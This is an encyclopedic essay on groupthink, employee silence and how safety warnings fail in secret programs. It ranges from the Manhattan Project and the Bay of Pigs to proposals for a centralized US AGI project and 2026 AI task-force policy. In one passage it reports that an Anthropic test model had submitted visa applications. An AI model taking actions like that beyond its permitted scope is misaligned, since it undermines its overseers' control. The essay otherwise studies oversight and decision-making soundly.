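# Groupthink and insulated judgment in secret high-stakes technology programs

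## What a closed program is, and how a warning can fail in one

The Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, tested its first device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The test was scheduled for four in the morning, but thunderstorms were passing over the site, and rain could have brought radioactive debris down on the land nearby. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its Los Alamos laboratory, consulted their meteorologist and delayed the test until 5:30. Nearby ranchers and townspeople had no warning. Soldiers stood by to evacuate them if the fallout became dangerous, and the Army afterwards told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Groves and Oppenheimer may have judged the weather as well as anyone could, but almost nobody outside the project knew there was a judgment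 to check. The same was true of a larger question, whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which the project's physicists had settled among themselves.

Groves and Oppenheimer had made a *safety call*, a decision to proceed, delay or stop when proceeding might cause serious harm. They made it inside a *closed program*, a technology program that keeps its work and decisions hidden from outsiders by law, contract or policy. Weapons laboratories are the usual example, but a private company that binds its staff to silence can run one too. Many closed programs also practise *compartmentalization*, dividing secret information so that each person receives only what their task requires. They also tend to run under *mission pressure*, pressure to proceed that comes from a deadline, a rival or the importance attached to the goal. In July 1945, for example, President Truman was in Potsdam,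 about to open talks with Stalin, and wanted to know whether the bomb worked.

Psychologists, sociologists and historians have long tried to explain how capable people make bad safety decisions. The best-known explanation is groupthink, Irving Janis's term for a group agreeing too soon because its members want unanimity more than they want to weigh the alternatives. Other explanations focus on employees' silence, schedules, divided information, or the confidence that access to secrets can give. Most of this work concerns spacecraft, weapons and foreign policy. It became relevant to artificial intelligence in 2024, when an official American commission proposed that the United States develop advanced AI in a program modelled on the Manhattan Project.

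### Secrecy, consolidation and insulation

People who invoke the Manhattan Project often have three properties in mind, though a program can have any one of them without the others. *Secrecy* means that outsiders cannot see the work, *consolidation* means that no other program exists, and *insulation* means that the people who decide hear few independent voices. The wartime bomb project was secret and had no American competitor, but it is harder to say how insulated its leaders were.

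American nuclear weapons design, for instance, has been secret but unconsolidated since 1952, when the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The Department of War's classified AI work is also spread across separate firms. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A working group of federal agencies is also to develop a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency will use to decide which new AI models count as "frontier" models under a voluntary scheme, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A developer may ask how the agency is likely to classify a model, but cannot inspect the benchmark.

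Consolidation can occur in public. No other particle accelerator reaches the energies of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, and the laboratory that runs it publishes its results and safety assessments. Insulation can also occur without secrecy. In January 1986 the space shuttle was a civilian program with a public budget and televised launches. The evening before Challenger flew, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets argued that the cold made a launch unsafe. The officials who gave final approval never heard of the objection, and the seven people aboard died.

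Conversely, a secret program may let in dissenting views. The committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1949 held clearances and met behind closed doors, but it recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb.

These differences affect which remedy could work. Publishing documents reduces secrecy but does not create a competitor. A second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but only if its staff are allowed to see the work. Bringing in reviewers reduces insulation to the extent that they do not depend on the program for their information, assumptions or careers. So opening up a closed program, or breaking up a consolidated one, may not fix what stopped the warning.

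### Four steps of a warning

Before a warning can change a safety call, someone has to notice the danger, that person has to say so, the message has to reach those who decide, and they have to weigh it. This division into four steps is a sorting device introduced here, not an established theory. A warning can fail at any of them:

1. **Noticing.** The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific in 1954, assumed that one isotope of lithium in its fuel would hardly react; it did react, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they expected.
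2. **Saying so.** Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy who had put his doubts about the secret plan to invade Cuba in 1961 into private memoranda, said little in the meetings that considered it and later reproached himself for his silence.
3. **Reaching those who decide.** About 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition to Truman in July 1945 that set conditions on any use of the bomb against Japan; it went up through the Army's chain of command and never got to him.
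4. **Weighing.** In January 1950 David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, began to put the case against a crash hydrogen bomb program to Truman, who asked whether the Soviet Union could build such a bomb and ended the meeting after about seven minutes.

A step fails when what it requires does not happen, whether or not the decision turns out badly. Large technical programs generate many warnings, and a good number are mistaken. Officials who hear an objection, examine it and reject it have completed the fourth step, even if they turn out to be wrong. This can be hard to judge from outside, as the last example shows. Truman had a written report from his advisers before the meeting, so the meeting's brevity is weak evidence about how much he had already thought about the decision.

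The historical record is also skewed toward warnings that were written down. A petition that someone received but never passed on survives in an archive, but a danger that no one noticed leaves no document, and a doubt that someone kept private usually doesn't either. Studies based on documents therefore tend to find failures of the third and fourth kinds. Secrecy makes this worse, because a closed program's papers may stay classified for decades. That is one reason so much of the best evidence comes from Challenger, where a presidential commission took public testimony soon after the accident.

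In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed safeguards for a closed AI project under direct government control. Her proposals cover much the same ground as the four steps, in different terms. She observes that new risks "will first be known to technical teams working directly with models". So that noticing them depends less on luck, those teams would test and report at regular intervals, for example every quarter, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed a capability on an agreed list. To make speaking up safer, she would add whistleblower protections and a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a surrogate to represent the complainant and keep them anonymous.

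For urgent messages she points to CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to carry warnings of national security threats to top officials, including the President. According to a declassified report, within its first year it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is unusually concrete evidence that an organization can repair the third step, but it measures only speed, and only for messages that someone had already decided to send. The system also had a gatekeeper. By 1979 any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it to its final destination.

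For the last step, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or block key decisions, such as training a new model. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden of proof would fall on those who want to proceed. Nobody has tried her proposals together in a project of this kind.

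### AGI and a sole AGI project

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, described AGI in 2024 as at least equal to human capabilities across all cognitive domains and said it would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", MeriTalk reported. A system could equal typical human abilities in every domain and still fall well short of outperforming the best people at every task.

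A *sole AGI project* is a hypothetical single program, national or international, that carries out all frontier AI development in its territory. It would be consolidated by definition, and its government would have strong reasons to make it secret too, because theft of a trained model would be a serious danger. Whether it would also be insulated depends on how its founders built it, and the arguments for and against having a single project depend partly on whether it would be insulated.

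A government could create such a project without buying or seizing the AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence. The Act also lets the President control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, so the government could direct scarce computing power to its own project and in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. Whether this is feasible is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable.

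### Where matters stood in late 2026

By then there were proposals for centralized AI development, but no sole AGI project. The commission's proposal remained the most prominent. On 19 November 2024 it made 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). A program with that purpose would be under mission pressure from the start. It would not necessarily consolidate AGI development, since Congress could fund it and still leave private laboratories free to continue their own work.

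Others have since debated both the idea and the comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. A month later, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs.

The US government has moved closer to the AI industry without merging the companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on that possibility in June. By December the administration held stakes in 41 companies across various industries and was weighing one in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A stake can give the government influence over a company, but the company's competitors stay in business. The Department of Energy also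 has its own AI program, which TRT World described as a platform joining the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents. The program is for scientific research and leaves frontier development to the companies.

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, coordinates federal policy under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force builds no models, though its name sounds more like a sole AGI project than any other body's does. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The Justice Department announced a similarly named unit on 5 November, which The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as coordinating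 the department's own enforcement work.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which set a 120-day deadline for its report to the President, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter also reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the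 initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

Much of the task force's early work concerns the third step of a warning, in which a laboratory tells the government. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches and hacks. A company can report only what its staff have noticed and been willing to raise, so the system depends on the earlier steps.

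On 3 December, members of the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the administration in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by the end of 2026. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

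## Groupthink: the theory and what tests of it have found

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, began developing the theory of groupthink after reading about the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He could not understand how President Kennedy's advisers, who were so able, had accepted such a poor plan. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, he suggested during a seminar on small groups that the advisers might have behaved like the ordinary citizens he studied, who tended to seek agreement when "a 'we' feeling of solidarity is running high". He looked for the same pattern in other policy failures, published the theory as a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982.

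In *Groupthink*, an early article on the theory, Janis thought that a group with clear roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could probably make better decisions than any of its members alone. He did not claim that every close-knit group suffers from groupthink.

### Janis's model

The model is a causal chain. Certain conditions make members seek agreement, which appears as eight symptoms. The symptoms lead to defects in how the group deliberates, and the defects make a good outcome less likely.

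*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the conditions for groupthink. Cohesion, meaning members' attachment to the group, is necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes likely when the group also has structural faults: outside opinion rarely reaches it, it has no tradition of impartial leadership, it lacks a methodical procedure for making decisions, and its members share a background and an ideology. Stress adds to the risk. It can come from an outside threat, when members have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or from a temporary loss of self-esteem caused by a recent failure, a task that seems too hard, or a choice with no morally acceptable option.

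*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the research and traces how this list grew. The 1972 version had only cohesion, insulation, leadership and procedure. Janis added stress and similarity among members after studying the Watergate cover-up, which he came to consider his best example.

The eight symptoms fall into three types:

- Members overestimate the group. They share an illusion of invulnerability and take the group's morality for granted.
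- They close their minds. They explain away warnings together and hold stereotyped views of their opponents.
- They push one another toward uniformity. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on dissenters, and some appoint themselves "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader or the group.

A group in this state considers too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It does not re-examine the option it prefers or the ones it has rejected. It looks for too little information, favours information that supports its preference, and makes no contingency plans.

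Self-censorship stops a warning at the second of the four steps, when someone has to speak up, and a mindguard stops it at the third. Most of the other symptoms affect how seriously a group weighs a danger it already knows about.

### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, in an invasion that the CIA had planned and Kennedy had approved. Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. According to Janis, Kennedy's advisers had accepted several assumptions that turned out to be false. They believed that the United States could keep its role secret, even after the news began to leak. They also thought that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force before the landing, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead, and that Castro could not put down uprisings. According to a lecture on the case from MIT OpenCourseWare,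 the planners also expected the exiles to be able to retreat to the mountains, though no one had looked at a map. Janis accepted that faulty intelligence was largely to blame for some of these errors, but he was struck that none of the advisers questioned the CIA's planners about them.

Several people did have doubts. Kennedy probably raised more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once and did not ask whether others shared it. He invited Senator William Fulbright to speak against the plan, then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, did not tell the group that three officials outside it, including his own intelligence chief, had strong objections. At a birthday party Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and Attorney General, told Arthur Schlesinger that the President had made up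 his mind and that Schlesinger should not "push it any further". When the President asked each member to vote for or against the plan, he did not call on Schlesinger.

The President and Rusk already knew Schlesinger's objections from a memorandum. If he had also pressed those objections in the meetings, the rest of the group would have learned that someone shared their reservations.

Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and many of the same advisers had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that his view would not settle them, and the advisers split into smaller groups to develop rival plans. They considered an air strike and an invasion before Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Beckner, in *Decision-Making during Crisis*, compared the two cases and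 Kennedy's handling of Vietnam, and found that the cases with more groupthink tended to have worse decision processes. Because so many of the same people took part in both Cuban decisions, differences in their backgrounds can hardly explain why the second went so much better, and the changes in procedure are a more promising explanation.

This contrast is not clear-cut, however. According to Esser, the psychologist Clark McCauley argued in 1989 that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The group quickly agreed that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and only then deliberated carefully about which one to choose. McCauley also counted how many of eight conditions for groupthink each of Janis's cases met. The Bay of Pigs met five, as did the careful choice of a blockade. The failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, which Janis also considered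 groupthink, met only three. The number of conditions met therefore did not reliably indicate which groups had decided badly.

By the late 1990s, historians of the Bay of Pigs also had declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs that Janis had lacked, and much of this material did not support his description of the decision. Gleijeses, in *Ships in the Night*, drew on newly released papers and interviews with people from the CIA, the White House and the State Department. He concluded that Kennedy's young staff were only part of the explanation, and that the CIA and the White House had misunderstood each other. The CIA's planners expected Kennedy to send in American forces if the landing was failing, while Kennedy thought the exiles could escape and fight on as guerrillas. American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut* blames Kennedy's decision to dismantle his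 predecessor's formal staff system.

A misunderstanding between two organizations is quite different from a close group agreeing too soon, but the two accounts overlap. Janis also observed that Kennedy, Rusk and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had "widely differing assumptions about the invasion plan", and he thought they had failed to discover these differences because they were reluctant to explain their reasoning. The newer evidence does most to weaken the idea that the group's warmth and solidarity silenced its members.

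### Experiments with small groups

Researchers cannot separate one cause from another in historical cases, so psychologists tried to produce groupthink in the laboratory. Matie Flowers (1977) ran an early experiment, described by Esser and by Aldag and Fuller, in which teams of undergraduates played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some teams consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers had trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. Each member also held facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could count how many of these facts came out in discussion.

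Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference. Flowers suggested revising the theory to remove cohesion as a critical variable, although Janis regarded it as central. She did not measure whether the open teams' decisions were better.

Carrie Leana (1985) asked teams of students to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. She also found that teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions. When those leaders stated a preference early, their teams tended to adopt it, although members privately agreed with the leader's choice less than members of other teams agreed with theirs. Contrary to the hypothesis she was testing, members of the less cohesive teams held back more information.

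*Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) compared groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions with groups whose leaders did not, and varied how inclined the members were to conform. Groups with promotional leaders showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided sooner. Groups of people inclined to conform were no more prone to groupthink than others. If these results hold up, replacing compliant people with independent-minded ones would help less than changing how the leader runs the meeting.

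The best experimental evidence that cohesion contributes to groupthink comes from Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, who in 1992 created cohesion by giving groups a shared label and having members discuss what they had in common. They threatened some groups with embarrassment by telling them that their videotape would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as the theory predicts, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when they had a ready excuse for failure, which suggests that members had been protecting their image of themselves as a group. Contrary to the theory, cohesive groups reported less self-censorship than the others.

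That recurring result may be less of a problem for the theory than it seems. Janis cited evidence that people outwardly conform less as a group accepts them more, because they worry less about punishment. He thought that in groupthink, members instead adopted the group's norms as their own and so had fewer doubts to suppress. But if so, a count of withheld facts is a poor measure of groupthink, and self-censorship is an odd choice of symptom.

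Esser cites a 1994 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of nine laboratory studies, that found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. There were signs that cohesion harmed decisions in larger groups when it came from members liking one another. Groups whose cohesion came from commitment to the task did not show this pattern.

### Tests on historical cases and on the whole model

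Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) returned to historical cases with a more systematic method called a Q-sort. A rater sorts a fixed set of statements about how a group works by how well each one describes the group being studied. Researchers can then measure how closely the resulting profile matches an "ideal" profile of groupthink or of vigilant decision-making. Tetlock's team did this for ten government decisions, sorting the statements from the point of view of writers who had published books and articles about each case.

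Esser reported that the profiles matched Janis's own classification of his seven main cases, with five resembling groupthink and two resembling vigilance. Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also resembled groupthink, but the American attempt in 1980 to rescue hostages held in Iran, in which eight servicemen died, looked more like vigilance. The rescue result is evidence that raters using the method do not just mark down any decision that ended badly. However, they relied on accounts by people who knew the outcome, some of whom may have read Janis.

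The team then estimated the strength of each link in the causal chain. Structural and procedural faults had a strong link to agreement-seeking, which had strong links to the symptoms and defects. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation were weak. These estimates are rough because they are based on only ten decisions, but they agree with the laboratory results about cohesion.

Separate evidence supports the last part of the theory. Poor deliberation, whatever its cause, does seem to lead to worse outcomes. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) scored 19 international crises for defects in how American presidents and their advisers had reached a decision. Crises with more defects tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and higher levels of conflict.

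Most earlier studies had tested only parts of the groupthink model. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, measured all 24 of its variables in 64 groups of four people, whose discussions he videotaped and coded. The results supported only two of Janis's 23 predictions about individual causes and effects. This counts against the model, but Park assembled the groups for the experiment, and their members had no shared history and no careers at stake. The results are therefore weaker evidence about leadership teams that have worked together for years.

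### Why leadership and procedure matter more than cohesion

In his review of both kinds of research, Esser found that leadership and procedure predicted groupthink more consistently than cohesion did. One likely reason is that people who like their group may want to preserve its harmony but may also feel safe enough to disagree. A leader's stated preference has no such offsetting effect. Once members know which answer the leader will welcome, they can go along with it whether or not they like one another or believe the answer.

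Two of the historical cases fit this explanation. Bertram Raven found that the members of President Nixon's Watergate circle lacked affection for one another and that loyalty to Nixon held them together. Paul 't Hart said much the same of the officials in the Iran–Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran. He described their "anticipatory compliance" with what they thought the President wanted.

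A procedure can counteract groupthink by making a group consider alternatives before it settles on one. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking in 1984 met most of the conditions for groupthink, including cohesion and stress, but Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead found none of the symptoms. They credited mainly the jury's methodical way of working.

Some of the evidence about leadership is close to circular. Aldag and Fuller pointed out that if a leader closes off discussion of alternatives, the group will, almost by definition, consider few of them. This objection does not apply to Leana's finding about private agreement, because the definition of a directive leader does not require members to accept a solution that they privately doubt. It also largely does not apply to Flowers's count of facts. A leader who presses for one solution does not necessarily stop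 members from reporting what they know, but in her experiment they reported less.

### What remains of the theory

Aldag and Fuller also complained more generally that research on groupthink had concentrated on failures. People who know that a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the process was bad, and will usually find symptoms if they look for them. Without comparable successes, nobody can tell whether the symptoms were related to the failure. People have since applied the label to the Challenger launch and to intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel who taught behavioural science at the US Army War College, objected in Yale Alumni Magazine that a bad decision may simply reflect bad information or bad assumptions.

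Confidence in a decision and pressure to agree occur in most groups that have to solve a problem, as Aldag and Fuller observed, while mindguards and self-censorship are more distinctive of groupthink. The social psychologist Robert Baron later argued that the symptoms are common in ordinary groups, even without the special conditions that Janis thought necessary. If Baron is right, the theory is weaker, but a group could silence its own doubters without being close-knit or in a crisis.

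In 1989, Janis rejected a looser version of the theory that defenders can use, in which a few symptoms are enough to diagnose groupthink. He wrote that practically all the symptoms should be present, along with the conditions and the defects. Few cases meet that standard. In 1998, Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory and valued it mainly for the ideas it had prompted. *Anxiety and defective decision making*, a later paper, defends the claim that anxiety drives agreement-seeking with a theoretical argument but no new data.

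The complete causal chain has little support, but several of its parts have better evidence, especially the effects of a leader who pushes a preferred answer. These parts do not depend on the rest of the theory being true.

### Conformity, polarization and groups that are right

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the standard demonstration of conformity. He asked people which of three lines matched another in length, a task nearly everyone could do alone. When confederates all chose the same wrong line, almost 75% of the subjects went along with them at least once, according to Bain & Company's *How group dynamics affect decisions*. The subjects were among strangers, so their conformity did not depend on attachment to the group. Many of them knew the answer they gave was wrong.

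Janis meant groupthink to go deeper than this, with members coming to believe what the group believed. But Esser noted that McCauley had concluded that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions involved public agreement without private acceptance. Schlesinger fits that description. So the Bay of Pigs decision, which inspired the theory, may owe more to ordinary conformity than to the process Janis set out to explain.

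Group polarization is a different process, in which people who lean the same way tend to lean further in that direction after discussing a question. In an experiment that David Myers and George Bishop published in 1970, prejudiced students became more prejudiced after discussing racial issues together, and unprejudiced students became less so. No one has to suppress a doubt for this to happen, and a group that starts out cautious can become more cautious. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggested that something similar happened in the Kennedy and Nixon groups, describing an escalating "runaway norm" in both.

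Researchers can partly separate these processes by asking members for their private views before and after a meeting. The group has conformed if those views stay the same while the public answers change, and it has polarized if they move further in the direction they already leaned. Diagnosing groupthink also requires knowing how the members reached agreement, especially whether they considered alternatives and shared what they knew.

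Groupthink can be hard to distinguish from sound judgment before the outcome is known, because the names of several of Janis's symptoms assume that the group is wrong. Confidence, for example, is an "illusion of invulnerability" only if the group is in danger. Agreement can also be good evidence that a group is right. Suppose five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and the advisers judge independently. If all five agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If four of them are repeating the leader's answer, their agreement adds no evidence and the probability is still 70%.

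The two groups look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires finding out how the advisers reached their answers, for example whether they wrote them down before the leader spoke. A group that fails such a test may still be right, but its unanimity gives others no reason to believe it. The DeLorean jurors acquitted, which required them to be unanimous, and the reason to trust their verdict is how they worked.

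### Which conditions a closed program supplies

Secrecy makes it easy for a group to become insulated, because few outsiders can hear about its decisions and fewer can argue with them. Security clearances and specialized recruitment may also make the group less varied. A rival or a deadline provides an external threat, and work on a dangerous technology may present choices with no morally comfortable answer. People who share a secret and cannot discuss their work at home may also grow close. Only two of Janis's conditions, a leader who is not impartial and the lack of a methodical procedure, have no obvious connection with secrecy, and these two have the most consistent evidence behind them.

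The evidence on insulation is thin. McCauley found that it was among the best predictors of groupthink in Janis's cases, along with promotional leadership and similarity among members. But Esser found only one laboratory study of it, by Moorhead and Ray Montanari (1986). In that study, insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as the theory predicts, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which the theory does not predict. People who know they are cut off may try to compensate if the rules let them.

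A closed program may also make its members less accountable to anyone outside. Marceline Kroon, 't Hart and Dirk van Kreveld (1991) had groups play prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot, and told some groups they would have to answer for their decisions. Those groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and were less willing to take risks. In a follow-up the next year, the benefits appeared mainly in groups of men.

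Janis cautioned that his recommendations for preventing groupthink were hypothetical. Some would work as well in secret as in public, such as having a leader keep quiet about their preference or having the group meet again to reconsider a decision before making it final. Others would be harder to follow in a classified program. Janis wanted members to discuss the group's deliberations with trusted associates and report back, but a member who did this with an uncleared associate could go to prison. He also wanted outside experts to come to meetings and challenge the members' views, but they would need clearances and permission to see the relevant work.

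## Why people who see a danger stay silent

In groupthink as Janis meant it, members come to share the group's belief, but a person can also stay unconvinced and say nothing. The two are hard to tell apart in a meeting but need different remedies. A leader who asks for more alternatives may help a group that has stopped thinking of them. Someone who already has an objection needs a reason to expect that raising it will be safe and worth the trouble.

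*Organizational silence* is the widespread withholding of concerns within an organization. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management researchers at New York University, proposed the term in 2000 to help explain why most employees might keep quiet about a problem that many of them can see. Silence stops a warning at the second of the four steps. Other warnings fail even though people speak up, as the engineers who opposed launching Challenger did.

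### How an organization goes quiet

*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's short version of their original paper, begins with top managers. Most people dislike negative feedback, and managers find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates than from their own bosses. Many managers also believe, though they seldom say so, that employees are self-interested and cannot be trusted, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization.

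These fears and beliefs lead managers to keep decisions to themselves and to see little point in surveying the staff. If employees criticize a proposed change, managers assume that the critics feel threatened by it or have not understood it. When managers do want an opinion, they tend to ask people who probably share theirs.

Employees work out together what their managers' behaviour means. Much of what they know is second-hand, and it can exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, colleagues may blame the objection and spread the story. A few ignored suggestions can also convince people that managers ignore all suggestions. Eventually most employees expect speaking up to be risky, useless or both.

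The cycle then sustains itself, because employees who feel shut out become less committed, and managers take this as proof that employees care only about themselves. Managers may also take the lack of complaints as a sign of consensus and success. Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be more common where the same top managers had worked together for years and where the hierarchy had many levels. They also thought employees would more easily come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous if they stayed a long time and depended on one another's work. A long-running closed program could easily have all these features.

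Morrison and Milliken built this theory on earlier research and did not test it in their paper. They did cite a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson argued in 2011 that employees often stay silent because they follow unspoken rules, not because they weigh the risk of speaking against the likely benefit, as the theory can suggest. They may have learned these rules long before they met their current boss. Detert and Edmondson identified five: criticizing a plan insults the boss who made it, nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution, nobody should go over the boss's head, nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others, and speaking up harms a career. Their surveys linked stronger belief in these rules to more silence. If Detert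 and Edmondson are right, a new and more tolerant manager may not hear much more than the old one did. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, a later study of such rules, notes that established methods of overcoming silence assume that people choose it deliberately.

The rule about solid data is a particular problem for safety because the first sign of a new danger is often an odd reading or a bad feeling about a design. An employee who waits for proof may not get it until an accident happens.

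### How silence passes for agreement

Colleagues can misread silence just as managers do. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague has doubts about a test. If people with doubts speak up 90% of the time, a colleague who says nothing has only about a 9% chance of having doubts. If they speak up 10% of the time, the chance is about 47%, so the engineer learns almost nothing from the silence. Engineers misread silence when they keep quiet about their own doubts but assume that colleagues with doubts would have spoken up.

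In what social psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately reject a view but think that most of the others accept it. Each doubter thinks they are alone, which makes speaking up look more dangerous and the doubt itself more foolish. Each person's silence then gives others a reason to stay silent. When everyone is waiting for someone else to object first, one objection can prompt several more, and removing the person who would have made it can keep the whole group quiet.

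### What the studies found

*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that its members can speak up or admit error without being punished or humiliated. Edmondson came to the idea through a study of eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors, but the units whose members rated their nurse manager and unit more highly had higher rates of detected errors.

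Her explanation was that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Harvard Magazine described nurse managers in the more open units who discussed their own mistakes with staff, while a nurse in a punitive unit said her manager had made her feel like a naughty two-year-old. In CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003), the management researcher Robert Sutton asked readers to choose between a unit that reports one drug error every 500 patient-days and one that reports one every 50. If staff in the first unit report only one error in 20, and staff in the second report all of them, the first unit makes twice as many errors.

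Eight units are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody can count the errors that went undetected. But the result is a good reason not to assume a program is safe because its staff report few problems.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, then studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. She asked 427 members to respond to statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and to report how often their team engaged in what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and looking for better ways to work. Managers outside each team separately rated its learning and performance. Members of the same team tended to agree about how safe it was, but safety differed considerably between teams.

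Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with learning behaviour as members reported it (1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation was 0.60 when outside managers rated the learning, and 0.47 with the managers' ratings of performance. Members' own reports probably gave a higher figure partly because people who are happy with their team may describe everything about it favourably. A team's confidence in its own ability predicted learning less well, and in members' own reports it added nothing once Edmondson had accounted for psychological safety. So a very able, confident team will not necessarily discuss its mistakes.

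Her interviews show what the scores meant in practice. One team, which stained furniture parts, was chronically short of staff but still looked for its own mistakes. When members suspected a fault, they asked someone outside the team to inspect the part without saying what worried them. By contrast, a member of a team that produced brochures complained that the leader did not want to know when things were going badly.

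Interviews elsewhere suggest that keeping quiet is common. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports that 34 of them (85%) had kept quiet about a concern at work. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. The sample was small and the interviews relied on memory, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people withhold a serious safety concern.

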